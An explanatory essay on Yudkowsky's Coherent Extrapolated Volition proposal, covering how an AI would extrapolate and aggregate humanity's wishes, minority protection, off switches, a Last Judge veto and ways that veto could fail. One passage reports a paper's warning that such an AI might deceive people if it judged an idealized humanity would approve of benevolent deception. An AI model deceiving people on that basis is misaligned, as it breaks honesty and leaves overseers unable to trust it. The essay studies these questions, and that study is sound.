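What someone wants also depends on the people around them, so the AI should predict what people would want if they *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky didn't want it to extrapolate who someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, because other people influence anyone's real future, and he hoped some of that influence would make them nicer. The AI might leave out some social forces, and it wouldn't have to search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He admitted that predicting social interaction was probably intractable, but thought the same was true of predicting an individual's volition.

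The AI would act *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges*. Some possible futures depend on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet. If the AI can't predict those decisions, it should keep the options open and wait for people to make them.

The AI would also act only *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*, meaning where different people's wishes support each other. This is separate from convergence, which concerns whether the AI can predict where people are heading. Yudkowsky stressed that the strength and clarity of people's wishes count along with their number, so coherence isn't a simple majority vote.

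The wish is also *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*, meaning the AI should count only the desires that a person would want it to count. It has to determine whether Fred wants his hatred included before it determines what kind of AI he would want. Finally, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted* refers to the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, points out that "knew more, thought faster" presupposes accuracy and competence, which people can test an AI for today. There is no similar test of whether a predicted Fred is more the person Fred wished he were. The paper also warns that the definition doesn't guarantee honesty, because the AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve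 of some benevolent deception.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Even if the AI follows the definition, it will be more certain of some predictions than others. Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe the possible problems. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with more elegant principles.

*Spread* is a measure of how unpredictable someone's volition is. A person may predictably want a banana tomorrow or predictably not want one, but if they have a 30% chance of wanting one, their volition is spread out. Wishing to be a better person can add to the spread, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be leaving hundreds of other decisions open. The same wish can also reduce the spread. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

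*Muddle* measures contradiction. Suppose a person wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. The AI can predict both reactions but still cannot satisfy the person.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. The person's actual decision is at zero distance. They would readily agree with a short-distance volition once someone explained it. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious to them after long education and argument. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to them. Fred's wish not to murder Steve is at medium distance. Yudkowsky suspected that people who could routinely modify themselves would call it short-distance, because regretting a murder after losing one's hatred would seem as ordinary to them as regretting box A after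 learning about box B.

Goertzel objected that Fred could develop into many different people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his own mind. If the AI averages these future Freds, the way it weights them might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. Part of this objection doesn't apply, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to estimate the whole range of future Freds and do less where they disagree, which doesn't require an average. The AI would also act on what humanity agrees on, so it would probably leave Fred's marriage alone. But someone still has to decide how far to extrapolate Fred and how much to reduce his hatred, and the essay gives no rule for either.

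### Why a "no" needs less agreement

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are clear and predictable on the question and face no strong disagreement. Coherence rises when more people agree, or when they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish. It falls when more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. He used "influence" for whatever the AI then does to serve the goals on which people cohere.

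Yudkowsky wanted wishes to prevent something to carry more weight than wishes to bring something about. If a narrow slice makes up 1% of humanity's possible futures, ruling it out leaves the other 99% open, while steering people into it closes them off. So the AI needs little agreement to rule out a narrow slice and much more to aim for one. The same rule covers demands disguised as prohibitions, because banning every future without some particular thing would rule out a wide slice and so need wide agreement.

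Spread, muddle and distance reduce the influence of a wish, and they weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. This may not be a good reason for the AI to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He wanted people's wiser selves to be able to warn them of something they would regret, but not to order them to do things they can't understand.

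Hibbard, who had proposed training AI on human happiness, noticed in 2005 that he had also recommended counting unhappiness more heavily than happiness. His rule is similar to Yudkowsky's, but it applies to what people feel, while Yudkowsky's also covers objections that no living person has thought of.

How the AI should add all this up is much less clear. Yudkowsky gave only one example with percentages, in which a strong and unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor and muddled preference of 60%. The essay contains no formula, so the following numbers are invented and only illustrate how this could happen. Multiply the percentage of people by the strength of their preference and by its clarity, which is 1 for a perfectly clear one:

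- The majority gets 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12.
- The minority gets 10 × 5 × 0.9 = 45.

The minority wins easily. But if its preference were only as strong as the majority's, it would get 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9 and lose. The outcome depends on the number 5, and Yudkowsky didn't explain how to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the cheesecake example too. Suppose the wish to promote cheesecake and the wish to protect it both start with a score of 400, and the AI acts on any wish that scores above 50. If great distance cuts a "yes" to a twentieth and a "no" to a half, the wish to promote cheesecake falls to 20 and the wish to protect it falls to 200, so the AI protects cheesecakes but doesn't promote them.

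Counting how strongly people feel, as well as how many agree, can protect a minority's concerns. In Arbital's example, a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most people wouldn't get much out of hurting them. But this approach can also give power to people with terrible wishes. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining people's wishes, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this method, delegates bargain over the decision, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator.

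Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% everything in return for not creating the hell. The 2004 essay doesn't use this method, and under its rules such a group could hardly get its hell, because nearly everyone would object. The group might still block things that others want, since blocking something takes less agreement than doing it. To prevent this, the AI would need a way to discount spiteful objections, which the essay doesn't provide.

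Before the essay was final, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's first procedure, because they could make it too hard for people to replace that procedure with a better one.

### When people don't agree

Several people asked how the procedure would force individual volitions to cohere. Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't. The AI is trying to find out what humanity wants, and one possible answer is that there is nothing humanity can be said to want in this sense. If the builders changed the question until it produced an answer, they would no longer be finding out what they set out to learn. A reference page on LessWrong quotes him explaining that "coherent" in the name means the AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that are coherent and keep acceptable options open elsewhere, not that those volitions are necessarily coherent.

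The disagreement would usually affect only some questions. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the builders should suspect that they had chosen a silly definition of volition.

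The same goes for a person whose wishes conflict. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no ranking fits all three preferences. The AI could still help by offering all three toppings at once, or by letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

If humanity's wishes turned out to be chaotic everywhere, the AI would stop safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky would then let the builders try again within strict limits. They could change how far the AI extrapolates people and choose between two orders of evaluation, but they could look only for coherence and would have to stop at the first acceptable result. Someone would also have to check that the answer made sense. If no version worked, the builders would have to give up.

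The limits exist because a search through many definitions will eventually find one that happens to produce agreement. Arbital similarly argues that if builders tried a dozen definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

### Why Yudkowsky expected agreement

Yudkowsky thought much of today's disagreement would disappear under extrapolation. Some of it comes from different guesses about facts, which people would correct if they knew more. Some comes from poor reasoning, which would improve if they thought faster. Other disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if they were more the people they wished they were, or from decisions they wouldn't want the AI to count.

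He also expected love to add up and hatred to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, or India and Pakistan, but each side's wish to harm the other is opposed by the other side's wish. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Yudkowsky compared love to bosons, particles that can share the same state, and hatred to fermions, which can't.

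Mutual hatred cancels out when the groups are of roughly equal size. If most of humanity hated the same small group, the hatred would add up just as love does. The small group's objections would count heavily, because stopping something takes less agreement than starting it, but cancellation wouldn't protect them. So the argument depends mostly on people's hatred fading as they learn more and become more like the people they wished to be.

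Hibbard doubted that the prediction would converge, however powerful the AI was. He argued that a prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that a single collective volition may not fit all of them. Goertzel had some evidence of a related problem from experiments with PLN, a program that reasons with probabilities. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, he sometimes ended up with a very different set, even though there was a consistent one close to where he had started. He admitted that this wasn't the same as extrapolating a person, but it suggests that a mind can remove its contradictions step by step and end up far from its original views for no good reason.

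*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, takes as its target many actors whose goals differ and change over time. It doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

Yudkowsky needed much less than a single endpoint. He thought the AI might estimate with 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. It may be possible to predict a whole population more reliably than any one member, just as a pollster can predict an election without knowing how any particular person will vote. He also guessed that the more obviously necessary something was, the more likely people's volitions were to agree on it. If he was right, Hibbard's objection would rule out a complete plan for the future but not a few urgent measures.

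### Emergency first aid

This is one reason Yudkowsky wanted the AI to limit itself to "emergency first aid" for civilization. If it only has to find measures on which people's possible volitions mostly agree, the extrapolation needn't be extremely detailed. He even allowed that people today might guess some of the results correctly, despite having crude models and little information.

He also guessed that people wouldn't want the AI to do humanity's work for it or decide its future. He expected them to want it to satisfice, meaning to accept a solution that is good enough across the range of predictions rather than look for the best one. A solution that is good enough for a statistical population might not match any individual's best decision, and he took this as a reason not to be in awe of the result.

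People also have to keep thinking for themselves, because the AI is supposed to extrapolate the way they work out moral questions. If they got used to asking their volitions for answers, asking might eventually become the only method they knew, leaving the AI no other method to extrapolate. Yudkowsky therefore guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He wanted it to "shut up and help".

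Goertzel raised a similar concern as an objection to the proposal. He thought that part of being Fred was realizing on his own that he didn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI decided this for him and arranged the world accordingly, he would lose some of his humanity. An AI that only gave first aid would leave Fred to find out for himself. The objection is stronger the more the AI does. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people's extrapolated volitions would determine how much it did, and his preference for first aid was a prediction of that result.

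### What the essay leaves open

In 2010, after six years of discussion, Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* still described parts of the proposal as underspecified and uncertain. Arbital notes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. A person could learn many true things in many different orders, and the 2004 essay doesn't explain which of them count.

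Yudkowsky worried more about the order of the AI's calculations. The AI has to predict the future to find out what people would come to want, but what it does in response will largely determine that future. The prediction therefore depends on its own result, and in 2004 he was still looking for a way to prevent an infinite recursion.

Words like "wise" raise a similar circularity. To ask how a wiser Fred would define wisdom, the AI would already need a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the present Fred and asking how he would define it if he knew more and thought faster. The AI can then ask that improved Fred the same question and repeat the process, tracking how far each version is from the present Fred. This avoids the circularity, but the starting point becomes important, and the AI may reach different answers if it improves Fred's knowledge and character in a different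 order.

Finally, the AI may not be able to predict people well without creating new ones. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Fred might be conscious, in which case the AI would be making and discarding people to learn what they want. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can roughly imagine each other without creating anyone, and he hoped that rough predictions would be enough. But a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. It might also keep the AI from working out people's views on some moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. Yudkowsky wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year," and left it unresolved.

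## Keeping programmers from imposing their own morality

Yudkowsky wanted the AI's values to come from a prediction about humanity rather than from its builders. He expected the first superintelligence to be more powerful than anyone who might object to it, so whoever chose its values would be choosing for everyone afterwards, including people not yet born. Even if the builders wrote their favorite moral rules into the AI out of kindness, everyone else would have to live under those rules.

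### What a short list leaves out

According to Yudkowsky, nearly everyone who proposed a morality for AI in those years offered a short list of principles. He mocked these lists as the "Four Great Moral Principles" or the "Ten Commandments", and argued that they would be a mistake even if an AI somehow followed them as intended.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine everything a person cares about as a long sum. U(x) is how good an outcome x is for that person, and its components U1(x), U2(x), U3(x) and so on stand for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers copy ten of these into an AI, as V1 to V10, the copies will be rough, and the AI and the person will disagree wherever a copy differs from the original. The AI will also have nothing for U11 to U245, where 245 is an illustrative number. He added that human psychology doesn't really run on utility functions, so writing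 it as a sum already introduces some error.

An AI with ten components would sacrifice the other 235 for any gain in its ten. It would take away all of people's liberty to make them slightly safer, because liberty has no weight in its sum. Yudkowsky's example was the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but care nothing for the other things people love.

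A longer list could still be incomplete. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which starts with life, health, pleasure and happiness and continues for another 25 items. According to the entry, even that list is certainly incomplete, and the only way to complete it is to study human minds. Programmers who did so would be trying to find out what people value instead of writing down their own principles, an approach much closer to the 2004 proposal.

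Yudkowsky's other objection was that moral statements make sense only to a mind that already has human emotions. He argued that people who write such lists imagine teaching them to an attentive human student, who would fill in the gaps with feelings the teacher shares. They don't notice how much they rely on these feelings because every human they have argued with had them. An AI built from scratch does not. If its programmers tell it to pay attention to social entities, it may fill the solar system with tiny agents that interact by pushing billiard balls around. He therefore thought that people who relied on such lists would probably kill everyone long before they could trap anyone in a world like the one in *With Folded Hands*.

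This objection is weaker against an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing, as today's language models are, because it can interpret a moral sentence much as a person would. But an AI can understand what people mean without acting on it, like the one in the car factory, and interpreting ten principles better does not add to them.

### Nobody gets a larger vote

Even a complete list that the AI understood perfectly would reflect the programmers' own morality. Yudkowsky held that the builders of a Friendly AI are "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger say than anyone else. He considered this a matter of professional ethics, as was the duty to get the technical work right. He also complained of being criticized for this position, which he put down to some people being terrified by the idea that anyone might claim to be fair. The 2001 design had already aimed at an AI whose values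 wouldn't depend on who had built it.

The same principle forbids programmers to favor people they consider wise. Samantha Atkins, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky answered in the essay, suggested that a rare individual might have a much better goal for humanity, perhaps one that most people would come to share when they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI was supposed to predict exactly what people would decide when they were wise enough. If the programmers wrote their own criteria for wisdom and kindness into the AI and had it look for leaders, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". And if even the best people alive weren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

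Yudkowsky would have let a majority of extrapolated volitions give wiser people more weight, although he strongly disliked the idea because it seemed to him like disenfranchisement.

Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would still affect the result. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. The programmers have to define "volition" before the AI can use anyone's volition to find a better definition, and different reasonable starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky himself had started thinking about volition while reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. He was fairly relaxed about the programmers' influence, since a bird chirping outside their window might also change the future.

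Programmers can influence an outcome without controlling it. A roll of thirteen dice can select one of about 13 billion numbers, and that number might decide a great deal. But rolling the dice doesn't impose anyone's morality, because nobody knows which roll leads to which outcome. Yudkowsky hoped that most of the programmers' choices would be similarly remote from politics. They would choose mathematical viewpoints and training games, and the first procedure wouldn't mention Democrats, Republicans or who should rule Australia.

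However, programmers can guess roughly who will gain from some choices, such as whom the AI should extrapolate. A reader who commented on Arbital's entry pointed out that one could count every living person equally, include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight people by their current influence, or count everyone who has ever lived. The reader thought that people could reasonably argue for any of these. Under the 2004 proposal, the extrapolated volitions of living people could extend the vote to others, such as chimpanzees, but only living humans would vote at first.

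### Stopping without steering

Yudkowsky also limited what the programmers could do if they disliked where the AI was heading. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He argued that changing a running extrapolation to get a better result would amount to taking over the world. But nobody is obliged to help build something they don't want to be part of, so the programmers may halt the work, hold a team vote to shut the AI down, or let someone else decide for them. They lose this right, and any special role, once they make the last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

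It makes sense to treat a veto differently from the power to choose an outcome, because programmers who can only say no can prevent a future they hate but can't make a future they would like any more probable. Yudkowsky argued that stopping would leave humanity no worse off than before, which is true if nobody else is about to launch something worse.

The programmers might choose a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome and return a single 1 or 0. Arbital illustrates why the answer should be so limited by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence. If they looked at the future it predicted, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat and override it. If they refused on principle to look, they might miss an error that turned their world into paperclips. A judge who can only answer yes or no could catch the error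 but would have little chance to put the glorious deaths back. The entry suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out. Looking could also be dangerous because the predicted future might contain things that hijack the judge's mind.

The judge's job would be very hard, because being horrified by a future isn't enough to justify rejecting it. Yudkowsky was sure that something about even a good future would horrify people today, much as most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. In one of his examples, the judge sees weeping parents whose infants the AI has let grow into something other than humans, and also reads wise philosophical arguments for allowing it. He didn't expect such a future, but he thought that if he wrote down ten questions this hard, he wouldn't get them all right.

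Yudkowsky hadn't decided whether a Last Judge was necessary, and he called it "nontrivial to set up safely". He trusted nothing until he had seen it work better than he did, so he thought the builders should first verify that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. He expected a finished theory of Friendly AI to settle what kind of verification was enough.

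A later LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, describes several ways the safeguard could fail. The switch might not work. Reckless builders might remove it because they are convinced that their AI has the right goal. Sensible builders might disable it after several vetoes because they think it is broken and fear that a rival team will launch something terrible. In another scenario, the builders give the switch to an extrapolated version of a person called Steve. If they misunderstand what a human mind is, the result may not quite be Steve. This mind may understand that the AI's goal is bad but feel too uneasy, as a non-human, to veto a human project.

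A judge could still be useful. The post compares one to a seat belt, which may help a sane driver but is dangerous to one who thinks it prevents all harm. Even with a judge, the builders would need a good procedure for the judge to approve.

In 2005, Hibbard objected to working out humanity's volition in advance and giving the result to a superintelligence as its values. He wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, as a check. In 2010, when a reader made a similar complaint, Yudkowsky answered that feedback is a form of information and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict most of it. He allowed that people might want to make some decisions themselves even if the AI could predict them. His answer is reasonable if the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a single judgment before launch would have to catch every problem, whereas continued feedback might reveal problems later.

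### Three tries

If the programmers switched the AI off because the predicted future was awful, Yudkowsky thought they could try a different procedure. They could instead extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. But he would call it gerrymandering if they went through many acceptable procedures looking for one that suited them especially well. He suggested allowing them at least three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future".

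The figure is the base-2 logarithm of 3, or about 1.58. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, so one choice out of three is worth a little more than one bit and one choice out of sixteen is worth four. Having n options can multiply the chance of getting any particular kind of result by at most n. To take some invented numbers, suppose that each procedure independently has a 20% chance of producing a future that the programmers find especially congenial:

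- With one procedure, their chance of getting such a future is 20%.
- With three, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.
- With sixteen, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

Yudkowsky thought that programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions. If the first try failed, they should rethink their whole strategy before trying again, and if they needed more than three tries, he would consider them incompetent even if they saved the human species.

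The calculation also shows that the ban on steering isn't absolute. A single veto can only stop something, but vetoing and trying again can make a preferred future more likely. Three tries keep this effect small only if the programmers' values don't influence what they try. If all three procedures contained a "push toward altruism", which is a moral preference, the programmers would have imposed it without using any of their 1.6 bits, because that figure measures only how much they choose among the options they wrote.

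Yudkowsky was stricter about retries when people's volitions did not cohere, allowing the programmers to look only for coherence. In this case the volitions do cohere, and the programmers are trying again because they think the answer is bad.

### When the majority isn't nice

Some people doubted that humanity deserved this much trust, since if most people are rotten, their extrapolated volitions might be no better. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with some idea of something nicer, and that idea comes from a human mind. The AI would extrapolate the part of people that reacts to a bad outcome with "Yuck", not the part that imagines the outcome. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the AI should extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred. Someone has to judge that compassion is better, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate people's ability to make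 that judgment.

But this works only if enough people make the judgment and care about it, and Yudkowsky saw that they might not. He asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or became nice when the AI extrapolated them. Ordinary selfishness would keep the other 80% from voting to send themselves to hell, but they might vote for a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't hurt the voters, and the victims wouldn't exist yet to vote against it. The majority might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility".

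He doubted it was likely, since the wish to be a better person seemed to him to exist in every culture. But he called this "worthless reasoning" because it rested on intuition, and he noted that history books rarely record what the less admirable half of humanity thought.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a minority would have the least protection when the majority was deciding whether the minority should count. His rules about coherence seem to protect minorities, because blocking an action takes less agreement than taking it, so a strong, clear objection from 20% of people should count for a lot. But before the essay was final, he decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's first procedure. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to replace the procedure completely, without having to compromise.

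*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a later post, generalizes the problem using the Condorcet criterion, a rule from voting theory that says an option must win if it beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose a powerful AI follows this rule when acting on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. If 51% of them rank the same outcome first, that outcome wins every one-on-one vote, however terrible it is for the other 49%. The 2004 proposal doesn't clearly describe an AI of this kind, because it counts how strongly people feel. But it comes closer to one the more easily a majority can rewrite the rules.

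### The bill of rights he refused to write

Christian Rovner, another reader, was uncomfortable that the procedure didn't rule out such a vote. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner felt this way because he thought some things were wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. An AI can find inalienable rights only in the minds of people who believe in them. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, the programmers can protect the right only by overruling humanity.

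Rovner said he didn't want a minority to have power over others, only over themselves. He said he was a libertarian, and that libertarianism means not imposing your will on anyone. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky had once held similar views but was no longer sure of them. He conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion.

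Yudkowsky also guessed that whatever replaced the first procedure would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that no later generation could repeal. He expected the majority to say afterwards that he should never have put those rights to a vote. He still refused to write them into the first procedure, because he thought he would make at least three mistakes in any list of ten. Programmers could at most appoint a Last Judge with an off switch.

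The reply is convincing against a detailed bill of rights. People disagree about rights, programmers are no better qualified than others to settle the question, and an AI that enforced a mistaken right forever would be hard to correct. But Yudkowsky went further and wrote that either humanity or the programmers must have the power to decide. That is too simple given his own admission about starting points, because programmers who let 80% of people vote away the standing of the other 20% have also made a choice that affects everyone.

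Yudkowsky's own reasoning also supports at least one guarantee. He preferred a collective procedure to an individual one because a collective procedure can turn into an individual one, but not the reverse. By that standard, the initial procedure should prevent the exclusion of a fifth of humanity, because once the AI stops counting these people, their objections can't bring them back. A rule that nobody may lose their place in the extrapolation would keep the procedure correctable without prescribing much about how people should live. Yudkowsky might answer that even this rule adds complexity and might forbid something that would turn out to make sense. The rule also wouldn't help the tortured beings in his example, who never had a place.

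*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) does include a guarantee. It proposes that the AI's target be a constitutional mechanism that keeps moral philosophy able to develop, with a protected welfare floor for existing beings whose welfare matters. Somebody has to decide how high the floor is and which beings it covers, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies, but to far fewer decisions than in a full moral code.

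### A veto for the contributors

Yudkowsky later considered giving the people behind the project more power than his 2004 proposal did. In 2010, a reader wrote that running the procedure on all of humanity was scary. Yudkowsky replied that he had been looking favorably on adding another check besides the Last Judge. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of the Singularity Institute's donors, weighted by the percentage of their income they had given or by some other measure of effort. The donors' combined volition could veto the whole process but not control its details.

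He saw that this would require a further change to keep the main extrapolation from deliberately trying to get just past the veto. Otherwise, the AI would adjust its plans until the donors could barely accept them, and even a simple yes-or-no vote would shape the outcome rather than only allow or block it.

Arbital's entry, which Yudkowsky edited, contains a more elaborate version for a case in which 90% of people are selfish:

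1. The AI extrapolates everyone, ignoring any concern they would have about the coming check.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and they vote yes or no on the result. If they vote yes, the AI acts on it.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act without caring about others.
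4. The contributors vote on this result too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors can choose among only three endings, so by Yudkowsky's measure they still have at most about 1.6 bits of influence. But they have a vote that nobody else has, which the 2004 principle of equal standing was supposed to prevent. The fallback also contains a moral judgment, that selfish people should lose part of their say. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, because people who think it's fine to act unilaterally can't complain when someone unilaterally leaves that part of them out. The filter still isn't neutral. It lets a small amount of the builders' values back in, because the alternative is to hand the future to people who might use it to hurt others.

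### Written values in 2026

Leading AI developers now write their models' values themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes". OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior.

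## Removing the reason to fight over the AI's values

If an AI will carry out whatever values its makers give it, everyone who disagrees with those values has a reason to seize the project, sabotage it or finish a rival AI first. Yudkowsky had dreaded such a fight since 2000. In 2004 he had in mind a fight over the initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs to work out what humanity wants. He looked for a procedure that people with opposite values could recommend to each other.

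### Dennis

People who doubted that any procedure could be fair to everyone sometimes asked about someone like Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky didn't try to convince Dennis. He asked the person who had raised the example what they would like him to do about it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone other than Dennis is advising the programmer on what the AI should do.
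2. The adviser can't ask for the world, because Yudkowsky strikes the adviser's own name out of any advice before reading it.
3. That leaves only general policies. "Give the world to anyone who claims it" would give it to Dennis or someone like him, and the adviser would get nothing.
4. So even a completely selfish adviser does best by telling the programmer to ignore such claims.

Yudkowsky said that he had never heard anyone make this objection on their own behalf, only on Dennis's. Anyone who proposed their own wish would have to answer everyone else's objections to it.

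A rule can be self-serving even if it names nobody. "Let whoever builds the AI decide" might suit the builders very well. In a 2015 reading group on LessWrong, a commenter argued that people accept shared rules only because nobody will let anyone else become dictator. On this view, it is rational to make the group that decides as small as possible while still belonging to it. The Dennis argument works on people who need the support of others, or at least their permission, so it is unlikely to persuade a builder who thinks this way and doesn't need anyone's help.

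### The al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky also heard the question "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?" He made it harder by assuming that they were brilliant enough to solve the technical problems of Friendly AI and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. In his scenario, they still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash and to subordinate women to men. They also hope that Islam will spread across the galaxies, and they worry that their AI will horrify future Muslim scholars.

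Suppose, one of the programmers says, that an atheist American Jew, just as careful as they are, were writing a superintelligence. The programmer asks what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam, and says they should follow that advice themselves, since they are also sinners.

Another programmer suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says. But he would never take that advice, and if he did, he might misread the book. They need advice that could rescue someone from a fundamental error he doesn't know he is making, and that he has a reason to accept. They find that he would have a reason to accept advice he would also want them to follow.

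Yudkowsky then imagined them advising him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and had grown up further with humanity. They would still fear that too many of his mistakes would survive, so they would tell him to extrapolate the rest of the world as well. They would prefer that he include only Muslims, but would know he wouldn't agree.

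Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they might still be worried. They would want the AI to extrapolate people to medium distance, even against muddled opposition from people's more immediate wishes, because they think everyone will have recognized the truth of Islam at that distance. Neither side knows what to say about long-distance volitions, so both leave that decision to the medium-distance ones.

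Both sides arrive at the same procedure, although the terrorists accept it because they expect it to lead to Islam, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect that. He also used the exchange to test his other choices. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI partly because the terrorists would sharply advise him against it, just as he wouldn't want them to write one.

### Why everyone alive counts

In this exchange, the programmers include everyone because neither side would accept a narrower group chosen by the other. Arbital argues more generally that Alice can't persuade other people that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's unless they think hers is closer to their own. If she has to win them over anyway, she may as well propose extrapolating all of them. Including everyone alive is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without bargaining because it stands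 out.

The dead are a difficult case for this rule. Some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to building AI, and their wishes would be less alien than an animal's. But they can't withdraw their support. Arbital notes that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out. The AI can include him later if most living people's volitions support it, and the same is true of animals.

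Young children and uncontacted tribes can't protest being left out, but coherent extrapolated volition includes them. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will have to live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. Some of these reasons are about fairness and have little to do with preventing a fight.

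A commenter on Arbital's page argued that giving everyone equal weight conflicts with the aim of preventing conflict. Equal weight would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to build an AI or stop one. The commenter thought the natural way to prevent conflict was to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. The commenter accepted that an enormous increase in wealth could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives. But more wealth doesn't settle disagreements among people who care about what the whole world is like.

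Giving everyone equal weight fits Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else, but it removes the reason to fight over the AI's values only if the powerful share that view or fear a fight more than they mind losing influence.

### What each side has to believe

The agreement between Yudkowsky and the terrorists depends on three beliefs, and the first is that they might be wrong. A believer who is sure that the Qur'an contains everything the AI needs, and that he reads it correctly, gains nothing by extrapolating anyone's volition. Yudkowsky made his terrorists unusually cautious for this reason. He argued that anyone able to solve the technical problems would have to be good at catching their own errors, and that it was only one step further to imagine them being cautious about morality too. That step is doubtful, because careful engineers may never question their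 religion or politics.

Each side also has to think that reflection favours it, or at least doesn't favour the other side too much. Arbital compares the situation to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One says 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would be unhappy with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they can agree to build an AI that works out the answer by weighing evidence correctly, because each expects to be proved right.

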